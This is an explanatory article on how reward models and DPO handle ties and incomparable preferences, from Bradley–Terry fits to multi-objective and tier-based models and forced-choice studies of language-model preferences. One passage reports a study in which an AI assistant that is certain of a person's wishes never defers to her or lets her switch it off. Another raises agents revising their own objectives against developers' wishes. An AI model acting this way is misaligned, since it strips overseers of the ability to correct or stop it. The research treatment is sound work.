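As with the coin answers about kidney patients, dropping ties makes people look more united than splitting them equally does. Lee drops ties in the main analysis to find the fewest votes that could be enough to show that one model is better. Splitting ties instead raised the number of votes needed to settle close contests, from 186 to 300 for a pair closer than 90% of the others.

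Lee also dropped ties from two other datasets. In Pick-a-Pic, which compares generated images, the ties were cases where people reported no difference. In BigCodeArena, which compares computer programs, they were answers of "Tie" and "Both Bad". Someone who answers "Both Bad" has judged both programs against a standard and may still think one is worse.

### Where developers use reward models in 2026

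RLHF attracted most of the attention in early 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Lambert now describes it as one part of post-training, the set of methods that turn a raw language model into a useful one. Another part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, covers tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum. Nobody has to compare two answers for these tasks, so the question of completeness hardly arises.

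Preference training mainly shapes style and, in Lambert's words, "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Developers therefore still rely on people to make the kind of comparison that Rosa found impossible. Some now also use comparisons made by other language models, because these cost less than comparisons made by human labellers.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

If s is an answer's score, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that someone chooses A over B as:

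P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, which measures how badly they predicted people's choices. For one comparison, the loss is:

loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scored 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores were equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scored 2 points lower. The training data contain a winner and a loser for every comparison, and the loss does not depend on whether the person hesitated.

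The formula puts a strong condition on the odds of choosing one answer over another. If people choose A over B three times as often as B over A, the odds of A over B are 3. In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that scores can match a set of choice rates exactly only if each answer can be assigned a positive number so that every pair's odds are the ratio of the two answers' numbers.

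### Three answers that no scores fit

Rosa compares three replies in pairs: a warm one (A), the same reply with a spelling mistake corrected (A-plus), and a blunt one (B). She chooses A-plus over A 95% of the time and otherwise clicks the wrong button. She can't rank A or A-plus against B, so she picks at random when the form makes her choose.

No scores fit these choices. A-plus and B each win half the time, so they must have equal scores. The same is true of A and B, so A-plus and A must also have equal scores. But for A-plus to be chosen over A 95% of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1, its score must be 2.94 higher.

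Training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the loss brings the predicted choice rates as close as possible to the real ones on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the three comparisons appear equally often, the best scores are 0.66 for A-plus, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

| | A-plus over A | A-plus over B | B over A |
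|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's choices | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Best fit, equal numbers of each comparison | 79% | 66% | 66% |
| Best fit, ten times as many of A-plus with A | 92% | 78% | 78% |
| Best fit, ten times as many of each comparison with B | 57% | 54% | 54% |

Every fit understates Rosa's one preference and adds two she doesn't have. The size of the added preferences depends on which pairs the developer collected. If most of the data compare A-plus with A, the model gives a lot of weight to correcting the spelling and still has to score B on the same scale.

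A good fit wouldn't show that Rosa's preferences were complete. Without A-plus, two equal scores would perfectly fit her even split between A and B. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits whenever developers draw the chosen and rejected answers for each prompt independently, as they might by using one generator for good answers and another for bad ones. In that case, the fit reflects how the developers built the dataset.

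### From a small lead to a fixed habit

The next stage of RLHF can make these differences much larger. It trains the language model to maximise the reward model's score, s, minus a penalty, scaled by β, for departing from its original behaviour. In theory, the optimal model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(s/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the language model originally gave A-plus, A and B equally often, and the scores come from the fit with equal numbers of each comparison. After training with a β of 1, the model gives A-plus 56% of the time, B 29% and A 15%. With a β of 0.1, it gives A-plus 99.9% of the time. Rosa would have been content with B half the time, but the model now almost never gives it, because of a score difference that she never expressed.

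Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out how it works. The trade-off above links an answer's score to how much training has changed its probability, so one can run the calculation backwards and read the score from the change:

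s(answer) = β log(new probability / original probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two answers' scores. DPO puts these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the language model directly. This removes a stage of training but still assumes that each answer has one score, which Rosa's choices contradict.

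Changing the loss doesn't help either. Identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, replaces the logistic formula with a squared error. With equal numbers of each comparison, it would produce the same ranking, with A-plus 0.3 above B and B 0.3 above A.

### What a choice rate of 50% can mean

Rosa split her choices evenly between A and B because she couldn't compare them. Other labellers could produce the same even split for different reasons. They might find the replies exactly equal, or they might be guessing, as someone without medical training might when comparing two answers about a drug. Or half might firmly prefer warm replies and the other half blunt ones.

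| Why A and B each win half the time | Choices between A-plus and B | The same labeller's choices when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| The replies are equal | A-plus nearly always wins | Vary |
| Rosa can't compare them | Still about half each | Vary, unless she follows a fixed rule |
| Labellers are guessing | Still about half each | Vary until they learn more |
| Labellers disagree | Still about half each | Mostly stay the same |

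Offering the improved reply shows whether someone considers the original two equal, for the reason given in the small-improvement argument. Repeating the question helps identify disagreement, and giving people more information helps identify guesswork. But if Rosa always picked the shorter reply when she couldn't decide, her answers would look the same as those of someone who firmly preferred B. Someone would have to ask her whether she had a preference to tell the two cases apart.

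Developers rarely have the data to make even the simpler distinctions. In Lee's Chatbot Arena data, more than 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so nobody could calculate how often people would choose one particular answer over another. A reward model trained on such data has to estimate that rate from comparisons of similar answers.

Disagreement between people needs a different remedy from conflict within one person. Suppose that half of the labellers rank A-plus first, A second and B last, while the other half rank B first, A-plus second and A last. Allowing for a few slips, their pooled choices match Rosa's, although each labeller has complete preferences. A separate reward model for each group would represent the labellers well, but this wouldn't work for Rosa, who belongs to neither group. Finding the groups is also difficult, because Raheja and Pochhi report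 a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences among labellers, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

Buyl and colleagues estimated how often principles conflict within a single comparison. They had GPT-4o, a language model, judge which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles for chatbots. In two datasets about safe behaviour, at least two principles favoured different answers in 15% to 20% of pairs. For example, advising someone to take an aspirin may be more helpful, but a principle of referring people to experts favours telling them to see a doctor.

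This share shows that annotators often have to settle several questions with one label. It doesn't measure how many pairs people can't rank, because many conflicts are easy to resolve. One of the two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, also has separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer, so anyone training on it can see when the two conflict.

Even when at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the alternative, labellers chose the alternative in 29% of cases in one dataset and 14% in the other. Some of these choices may be mistakes and others may reflect considerations missing from the list of principles, so an analyst can't treat every unexpected choice as a sign of incommensurable values.

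### When forced answers look like mistakes

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person can look error-prone if a form makes her choose between options she can't compare. They assume that she has two utility functions and, whenever she has to choose, combines them using a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If τ is the spread of the weights, the chance that she chooses x over y is approximately:

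Φ( (average utility of x − average utility of y) / (τ × |[f(x) − f(y)] − [g(x) − g(y)]|) )

Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve, so Φ(0) is 50% and large numbers give probabilities close to 100%. The average utilities use her average weight. The last term measures how much her two functions disagree about the pair. The more they disagree, the closer the probability gets to 50%.

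Nora, who couldn't rank law against music, had two functions of this kind. Suppose her weight averages 0.5 with a spread of 0.1. She will always choose improved law over ordinary law, because its utility is higher by the same amount under both functions. She will choose improved law over music 73% of the time, and ordinary law over music 50% of the time. An observer who assumes she has one utility function will conclude that she makes many mistakes when comparing law with music and none when comparing two law careers.

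The ordinary random utility model, in which errors are equally large for every pair, can't describe this pattern. Under that model, a 73% choice rate implies that improved law is slightly better than music. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish Nora's case from that of someone who has one utility function but can't detect small differences. That person would also hesitate between two similar law careers.

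The result depends on how people choose when they have no preference. If Nora used the same weight every time, her answers would be consistent, and the observer would wrongly infer that she has a complete ranking. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of choosing at random would also make her look irrational. Forced answers can therefore make a person with incomplete preferences appear to have a complete ranking or appear irrational, depending on whether her tie-breaking habit is stable.

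Mistaking conflict for error could affect how an AI assistant treats the person it serves. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which an assistant can act on its own plan, do nothing, or defer to a person, who can approve the plan or switch the assistant off. If the assistant is certain what the person wants and expects her to make mistakes, it never defers, because deferring can only lower the expected result. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that used only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while assistants that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

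If the person can report that two options are incomparable, and the assistant learns several utilities for her, a rational person no longer looks error-prone and deferring to her is never the worse action. But the danger in the original game comes from both the forced answers and the assistant's certainty. An assistant that was uncertain about her utility could still defer to her even if her answers looked erratic.

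### Models that allow cycles

Some researchers have stopped using a single score for each option because people's choices can be cyclic. For example, people may choose an apple over a banana, a banana over cherries, and cherries over an apple. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle because the apple's score would have to be higher than itself.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a model that can. It gives each answer a list of numbers, and calculates a separate score for every pair of answers. If each list contains two numbers, x and y, the score for answer 1 over answer 2 is:

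s(1 over 2) = x₁y₂ − y₁x₂

The same logistic formula then turns this score into a probability. On a test of cyclic preferences, the model was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The model also did better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their model can match any set of pairwise choice rates if the list of numbers for each answer is long enough. Matching Rosa's choices takes only two numbers per answer. If A-plus is (1, 0), A is (0, 2.94) and B is (0, 0), the model gives A-plus a 95% chance of being chosen over A and gives B an even chance against either.

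But the model still can't represent "neither". Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score, so the chances of choosing each one always add up to 100%. Allowing cycles drops the assumption of transitivity but keeps completeness, because every pair in a cycle is still ranked. Someone who looked only at A and B would see 50% and couldn't tell whether Rosa found them equal. They could rule out equality by also looking at A-plus, which they couldn't do with Bradley–Terry scores.

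The result depends on how developers use the model. One method trains the language model to give answers that would often beat a fixed rival's. If the rival gives A-plus, A and B equally often, A-plus wins 65% of the time, B 50% and A 35%, which again produces a ranking that Rosa never gave. Another method looks for answers that do as well as possible against the strongest rival. Any mixture of A-plus and B then guarantees a win rate of at least 50%, and including A lowers that guarantee. This method rules out only A, the only reply that Rosa ranks below another, and leaves the choice between A-plus and B open.

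### Whether a system needs a ranking anyway

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to reward models because a single score cannot represent a gap in someone's preferences. They give the example of a person choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They apply the same criticism to DPO. They also worry that AI systems will steer people towards particular careers or kinds of society before those people have formed a preference.

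Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one advantage for another. They also note that labellers typically judge answers by a standard, such as how well each one follows the instructions, rather than by what they want overall. This makes labellers less likely to face two answers they can't rank, though Rosa's trouble was that both replies were helpful in different ways. The paper is a broad critical review and doesn't measure how often such cases arise in training data.

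A developer could answer that the chatbot has to send the panicking user one of the two replies, whatever Rosa thinks. It therefore needs some ranking, and one that fits most people's choices seems better than none.

But even without a complete ranking, the system could send a reply by choosing a maximal option, as Nora can. It would discard A, which is worse than A-plus, then pick between A-plus and B at random or by another rule, such as choosing the length the user usually likes. Benavoli and colleagues note that two-stage procedures like this explain many patterns in human choice.

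The developer might answer that a full ranking is just a convenient way of making the second choice. That would be true of a weighted average of Rosa's utilities, which never contradicts a preference she has. Bradley–Terry scores offer no such guarantee. Suppose a developer adds B-plus, the blunt reply with its own spelling mistake corrected, and collects these comparisons from Rosa:

| Comparison | Times asked | Rosa's choices | Best fit |
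|---|---|---|---|
| B-plus over B | 200 | 95% | 88% |
| A-plus over B | 200 | 50% | 57% |
| B-plus over A | 200 | 50% | 57% |
| A-plus over A | 20 | 95% | 21% |

The fitted model prefers the warm reply with the spelling mistake (A) to the corrected version (A-plus), although Rosa chose the corrected one 19 times out of 20. Her random choices make A-plus look about as good as B, and A about as good as B-plus. Since B-plus is much better than B, the model ranks A above A-plus. With equal numbers of all four comparisons, it would instead give A-plus a 72.5% chance of being chosen over A. The error therefore occurs only when the dataset is uneven, but developers seldom collect every comparison equally often. Leaving out the pairs that Rosa couldn't compare but was forced to answer would have avoided it.

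Even a ranking that respects all of Rosa's preferences could have bad effects when a system applies it to millions of conversations. Raheja and Pochhi describe how a language model trained without a penalty for change comes to give only the highest-scoring answer, which researchers call preference collapse. Users who would have liked the blunt reply would then never see it. The penalty limits this effect, but as the earlier calculation showed, a weak one may barely slow it.

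The system could also give a reply other than the two on Rosa's screen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a good assistant should recognise when a choice is hard, help the person understand it, and not pretend to know which option is best. If a user asked whether to emigrate, such an assistant would explain what each choice involves and leave the decision to the user.

A defender of reward models can accept that the user can't rank the countries, because the labellers rank answers instead. If they prefer an answer that sets out both sides to one that picks a country, an ordinary reward model can learn to score that answer higher. This defence works only if the labellers see such an answer and can rank it against the others.

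## Preference models that accept "equal" and "cannot compare" as answers

Rosa could not rank a warm reply to a panicking user against a blunt one, and the Bradley–Terry model had no way to record that. Statisticians extended the model decades ago to allow ties. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed models that also accept "cannot compare" as an answer.

### Models with ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe the two standard extensions and use both to train language models. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that people cannot perceive very small differences, so a judge will declare a tie unless the difference she perceives exceeds some threshold. If A scores d points more than B and the threshold is α, their model gives:

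P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − α))

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−d − α))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With a threshold of zero, nothing remains and the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

Davidson (1970) wanted to keep a property of Bradley–Terry that Rao and Kupper's model lacks, which is that the odds of A beating B, leaving ties aside, are always e^d. He also assumed that the chance of a tie is proportional to the square root of the two winning chances multiplied together. The result is:

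P(A over B) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

Here ν controls how common ties are. If equally good answers tie half the time, a 2-point lead gives A a 71% chance of winning and a 25% chance of a tie in Rao and Kupper's model, compared with 53% and 39% in Davidson's.

Developers usually discard close pairs before training. When Chen and colleagues kept them for translation and summarising, ordinary direct preference optimisation produced worse models. When they replaced Bradley–Terry with either tie model, the close pairs did no harm, and the trained models stayed closer to their original behaviour. Discarding the close pairs also had a drawback, since a translation model trained only on clear preferences gave most close pairs a probability near 0 or 1, as if one answer were obviously better.

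Nobody had declared these ties, however. For translation, the researchers treated the two versions with the most similar scores on an automatic quality measure as tied. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a tie model to reward models and finds that ignoring ties biases estimates of preference strength, but it leaves datasets with human-labeled ties to future work.

### Why a tie is not a "cannot compare" answer

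Training on a tie pulls the two scores together, which is right if the replies are equally good. Suppose Rosa's form has an "equal" button, and she presses it whenever she cannot compare two replies. She prefers the warm reply with its spelling corrected (A-plus) to the uncorrected one (A), but calls both equal to the blunt reply (B).

Rao and Kupper's model can fit these three answers. If A-plus scores 10, B scores 0 and A scores −10, with a threshold of 15, the model predicts each answer with a probability above 99%. A-plus leads A by 20 points, which is above the threshold, and the other leads are only 10. But these scores place B halfway between the two warm replies, and the model represents Rosa's difficulty as a failure to notice small differences.

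Adding B-plus, the blunt reply with its own spelling mistake corrected, makes a good fit impossible. Rosa prefers B-plus to B, but can't compare either blunt reply with either warm one. Whatever the scores are:

(A-plus − A) + (B-plus − B) = (A-plus − B) + (B-plus − A)

If both corrections on the left exceed the threshold, at least one of the leads on the right must exceed it too, so the model has to predict a preference that Rosa doesn't have. Davidson's model has the same problem, because its chance of a tie also depends only on the difference between two scores.

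People declare ties for many reasons. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes from chatbot arenas, where 30% to 40% of votes were draws. Rating systems normally respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions of later votes, including later draws, by an average of 0.5% to 3% depending on the rating system. Draws were about 35% more likely when the question was very easy or had an objective answer, and had little to do with how close the models' ratings were, although Lee did find more ties between closely matched models. Two models of unequal ability can both answer an easy question correctly, so even an accurate draw may be weak evidence of how the models compare.

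*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of 1.8 million arena votes, counts both ordinary ties and votes of "both are bad" as half a win for each side. This hardly matters for rating whole models, since ratings based on decisive votes alone correlate with the study's main ratings at 0.999. But it would matter to someone who wanted to know which answers people could not compare.

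### Four answers and several utilities

Drago and colleagues give each option a utility on every objective, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. To compare A with B, their model subtracts B's utilities from A's, which leaves one difference per objective. It then scores the four possible answers:

- "A": half the sum of the differences
- "B": minus half the sum of the differences
- "Equal": α
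- "Cannot compare": β + γ × √d × the standard deviation of the differences, where d is the number of objectives

The probability of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. α and β describe how readily a person answers "equal" and "cannot compare", respectively, and γ describes how sensitive the person is to conflict between objectives. If A is better on one objective and worse on another, the differences are widely spread across objectives, which raises the probability of "cannot compare".

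Suppose Rosa's two objectives are calming the user and getting them to bed. The warm reply scores 10 and 0, the blunt one scores 0 and 10, and the corrected warm reply scores 15 and 5. With α at 2, β at 0 and γ at 0.5, the model predicts:

| Comparison | First reply | Second reply | Equal | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus with A | 94.6% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| A with B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.2% |
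| A-plus with B | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 88.3% |
| A with an identical copy | 9.6% | 9.6% | 71.1% | 9.6% |

No tie model could produce this pattern. Correcting the spelling improves A without making it clearly better than B, and "equal" is the most likely answer only when the replies are equal.

With a single objective there is only one difference, so the standard deviation is zero and conflict is impossible. Setting β to minus infinity then removes the "cannot compare" answer and gives Davidson's model with ν = e^α. Setting α to minus infinity as well removes ties and gives the Bradley–Terry model. The older models are therefore special cases in which the analyst assumes one objective and rules out one or both of the extra answers.

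Drago and colleagues note that people may also fail to compare two options because the question is ambiguous or information is missing. Their model covers only conflict between objectives, so if a labeller ticked "cannot compare" because she didn't understand the question, her answer would be wrongly counted as such a conflict.

### The costs of the fourth answer

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores, which means that halfway between any two points, the loss is never higher than the average of its values at those points. The loss for a "cannot compare" answer is not convex. In Rosa's example, it is 0.01 when she compares A with B, because the model expected that answer, and also 0.01 when the replies appear in the opposite order. Swapping the replies reverses the sign of each difference, so halfway between the two sets of differences, every difference is zero.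 The replies would then be equally good and "cannot compare" would be unlikely, so the loss would be 2.3, which is higher than the average of 0.01.

Drago and colleagues prove that no reasonable model with two or more objectives has a convex loss. They require only that the most likely answer is a preference when one option is far better on every objective, "equal" when the options don't differ, and "cannot compare" when each option is far better on some objective. Without a convex loss, training can stop at utilities that no small change would improve, even though much better ones exist. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "cannot compare" answers and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. They give a procedure that finds the best utilities for two objectives but leave the problem open for three. In their model the loss stays convex when the only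 answers are "equal" or a preference for one option, so developers have a practical reason to discard "cannot compare" answers.

The other drawback is that the answers may not reveal the separate objectives. Suppose there are three, and A is 3 points better than B on one of them and equal on the others. Or suppose A is 2 points better on two objectives and 1 point worse on the third. The differences add up to 3 in both cases and have the same standard deviation, so the model predicts the same answers, even though choosing A requires a sacrifice only in the second case.

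This ambiguity can affect the whole dataset. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities predict every answer equally well. With two, the answers determine everything except which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. The answers always determine the sum of the utilities, but a developer who trained a system on the sum alone would again be using a single score.

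If A is better on every objective, a preference for A should be more likely than "cannot compare", even if A is much better on one objective and only slightly better on the rest. With four or more objectives, no value of γ can guarantee this and also meet the basic requirements. Drago and colleagues illustrate their model only on a small simulated grid, so we don't yet know how well it fits real people's answers.

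### Separate scores for and against

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, start from a person's priorities, such as saving as many people as possible or protecting family. Each priority has a weight. Those that favour A add to a score for A, in proportion to their weight and to how strongly they favour it, and those that favour B add to a separate score for B. The person's state of mind depends on the total of the two scores and the difference between them:

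- If the total is below one threshold, she is indifferent, because nothing she cares about is at stake.
- If the total is high enough but the difference is less than a certain fraction of it, she is in conflict.
- Otherwise, she prefers the option with the higher score.

The table applies this to a runaway trolley, with both thresholds at 0.25 and invented scores.

| Whom or what to spare | Score for the first | Score for the second | Total | Difference | Result |
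|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |
| Her mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 1,000 strangers or one stranger | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Prefers the first |

A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it would predict the same nearly even split for the sandwich and for the mother.

Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are the special case of theirs in which both thresholds are zero. The total is never below zero, so the person is never indifferent. The difference is never smaller than zero times the total, so she is never in conflict either. She therefore always answers "A" or "B", with probabilities that depend only on the difference. That difference equals the weighted sum of A's utilities minus the weighted sum of B's, so each weighted sum can serve as a single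 score. Conversely, any single score can serve as the utility for a single priority. A person in this special case might still have strong priorities on both sides, but her behaviour would not distinguish her from someone who barely cared.

The proof also requires that every priority can be applied to each case separately, and some can't. Suppose someone must allocate two goods between Ann and Ben, and wants each of them to get one. Who should get the first good depends entirely on who gets the second. If an interviewer asks her about the first good alone, half of the possible arrangements favour Ann and half favour Ben, so the wish for equality cancels out. Flanigan and Si show that no number of such questions could reveal how much weight she gives to this kind of priority. Adding a "cannot compare" box wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from asking about one good at a time.

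### Simulations of forced and reported indecision

Flanigan and Si also simulated people who had to choose between candidates with five features, such as a patient's age or number of dependants. A learning program asked them questions to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. It assumed a Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated people departed from that model whenever they were indifferent or in conflict. The researchers then used each person's true weights to measure how much worse the program's choices were than the best ones, as a share of what was at stake.

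| How people answered when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that favoured either option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers therefore did little harm on average but could lead to serious mistakes in particular cases. They also distorted the estimated weights by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When people followed their most important priority, the program overestimated its weight in 38 of 40 runs.

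In another simulation, people could report that they were undecided. These results are for thresholds of 0.4:

| What the program did | Error in the weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Used reports of indifference and conflict | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forced a choice, with errors that fitted Bradley–Terry | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discarded undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

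The comparison with the middle row matters most, because the forced answers there matched the program's assumptions perfectly and the program still learned more slowly from them. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the two scores are close, whereas a choice shows only which score is probably higher. Allowing undecided answers stopped helping only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about almost everything.

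Real people's answers would probably help the program less, because the simulated people followed the model the program assumed and reported indifference without random error. The program also knew in advance which features mattered. The results are good evidence that undecided answers contain useful information, but a weak basis for predicting how many questions a real survey could save.

### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

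Kangyu Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents cannot identify incommensurate options, because engineers design them to optimise. An agent with several objectives usually either combines them into a weighted sum or lists the Pareto-optimal options. With a weighted sum, any two options are either ranked or exactly tied. An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative beats it on one objective without losing on another.

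The Pareto list doesn't identify hard choices either. Preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, because each offers something the other doesn't, but the choice between them is easy. Two baskets of fruit that a shopper likes exactly equally could also be on it. Wang adds that random behaviour is no better as a sign of a hard choice, because an agent may be equally likely to choose either option when it is uncertain or when the options are equal.

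This objection to both methods is convincing, but it applies less well to models that learn from "cannot compare" answers. With the settings used for Rosa, Drago and colleagues' formula gives an 89% chance of a preference for an option that is 20 points better on one objective and 1 point worse on the other. Large advantages can therefore outweigh small disadvantages, as they should with the genocide and the cake. Flanigan and Si's thresholds have the same effect.

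Wang instead proposes giving an agent several reward models that weight its objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers an option if all the models score it highest, and treats the choice as hard if they rank the options differently. A small improvement to one option usually won't bring the rankings into agreement, so the proposal passes the small-improvement test. It implements the multi-utility representation, with each reward model corresponding to one of Nora's utility functions.

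Wang presents this as a concept and has not tested it. Choosing the weights would be the difficult part. Reward models often rank options differently because they were trained on too little data, and an agent that treated every such difference as a hard choice would mistake a lack of data for a conflict between values. Including one model with extreme weights would also make many easy choices look hard. To set the range properly, developers would need to know which trade-offs people accept, which they reject and which they can't judge, so they would probably still need to ask people for "cannot compare" answers. "Equal" answers would be rare, since models with different weights will hardly ever all give two different options equal scores.

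### Whether people can tell the two answers apart

Wang doubts that surveys could supply such answers. Incommensurability is an unfamiliar idea, and distinguishing it from indifference and uncertainty takes careful thought that most respondents haven't done. Relying on trained experts instead would make the results less representative.

The evidence is mixed on whether people can use both answers sensibly. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants almost never answered "I don't know" about two identical gambles, which suggests that people can, at least in an easy case. But many of Cettolin and Riedl's participants said they were indifferent more often than they could actually have been.

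Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs in at least two of the three choices. But the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech. The transcripts show that people hesitate over these decisions, but not whether they could say why.

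Wang's objection may matter less for learning preferences than for deciding what to do. In the simulations, a program that received a single answer of "undecided" learned almost as fast as one that received "equal" and "conflict" separately. A survey could therefore combine the two answers and lose little accuracy, provided the analyst didn't treat every such answer as "equal".

An analyst can also detect incommensurability even if respondents don't understand the concept, because the small-improvement test uses only ordinary comparisons. Asking the extra questions about every pair would be expensive, but a developer could ask them about a sample.

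### Partial rankings for groups

A group may have no clear ranking even if every member does. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts options into tiers and compares only options in different tiers. The analyst sets a limit on dissent. If the limit is 20%, the ranking may not put Y above X when more than 20% of people consider X at least as good as Y. Two options go into the same tier if the limit rules out ranking either above the other, whether directly or through a chain of other options.

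With a limit of zero, the ranking contains only comparisons that nobody disputes. Raising the limit produces more tiers but overrules more people. Kadekodi and colleagues needed a limit of 48% to produce a complete ranking of ten kinds of sushi from 5,000 people's preferences. An ordinary voting rule would have given a complete ranking without showing how contentious it was.

They also used the method to combine five people's judgements about which chatbot conversations were toxic, and trained a classifier on the result. Its average error, measured against the opinions of 118 other people, was 39.9%, compared with 44.5% for a classifier that used a points-based voting rule. However, the researchers dropped every "unsure" answer before combining the judgements, so the method preserved disagreement between people but not each person's indecision.

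Tiers would not suit a group of people like Rosa, who would all prefer A-plus to A but could not rank either against B. If the analyst entered "cannot compare" as a tie, B would have to share a tier with both A-plus and A, which would put all three replies in one tier. The ranking would contain no invented preferences, but it would omit the group's only shared preference, A-plus over A. A partial order could keep that preference by ranking A-plus above A and leaving B unranked against both.

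The method also needs many judgements of the same options. Kadekodi and colleagues treat missing answers as ties so that later answers cannot overturn a comparison, but they acknowledge that sparse data can leave every option in the same tier. Most preference datasets for language models are sparse in this way.

### Acting on a "cannot compare" result

A system whose model predicts "cannot compare" still has to act. After discarding any option that is worse than another, it could ask the user, defer to someone else, choose at random or follow a fixed rule.

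Asking the user is often best when they are present, because the model predicts what labellers would say, and the user may have a clear preference. For example, someone panicking about a presentation may know that blunt advice helps them. A question can also clear up an ambiguity or supply a missing fact. Asking is less useful when the user is as torn as Rosa was.

Deferring to a person takes time. Wang points out that a self-driving car might face many hard choices on a single journey, and that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. The same applies to automated trading. Deferring makes more sense for decisions that are rare, slow and important, such as which policy to adopt for allocating donated livers.

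Random choice is quick and seems acceptable when the stakes are low, as in Wang's example of choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. A coin toss seems less fitting for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother. A fixed rule is easier to predict and check than a coin toss, but it favours the same kind of option every time, as the kidney exchange's scores did.

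The difference between "equal" and "cannot compare" matters when a system chooses which reply to send, even if it hardly affects learning. If two replies are exactly equal, any small advantage makes one the better choice, so the system should send the one that costs less to produce. If they are incommensurate, a small saving doesn't make the cheaper reply the better choice. The system may still send it, but if it always does, it will be choosing by cost in every such case, although nobody judged that cost should outweigh the other reply's merits.

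Wang also considers agents that resolve hard choices as people sometimes do, by reconsidering what they care about until they form a preference. No current technology lets an agent do this with anything like human autonomy, and Wang is unsure whether developers should want it. An agent that could revise its objectives whenever a choice was hard might revise them in ways its developers would reject, and people may want to make some of these decisions themselves.

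## Measuring the preferences of language models by forced choice

Researchers also ask language models what they prefer, partly because a model that ranks some outcomes above others might act on that ranking when people rely on the model. Most of these studies force a choice, as Rosa's form did, and some researchers conclude from the answers that larger models have more complete preferences. A preference here can be just a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, so these studies don't need to assume that models have feelings.

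### From forced answers to a utility scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Their method has four steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes and ask which it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B".
2. Ask again, usually ten times, and also swap the order of the outcomes. The share of answers for each outcome, averaged over both orders, counts as the probability that the model prefers it.
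3. Fit a random utility model to these probabilities.
4. Pick more pairs to ask about, mainly outcomes with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far, and fit the model again.

They used a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

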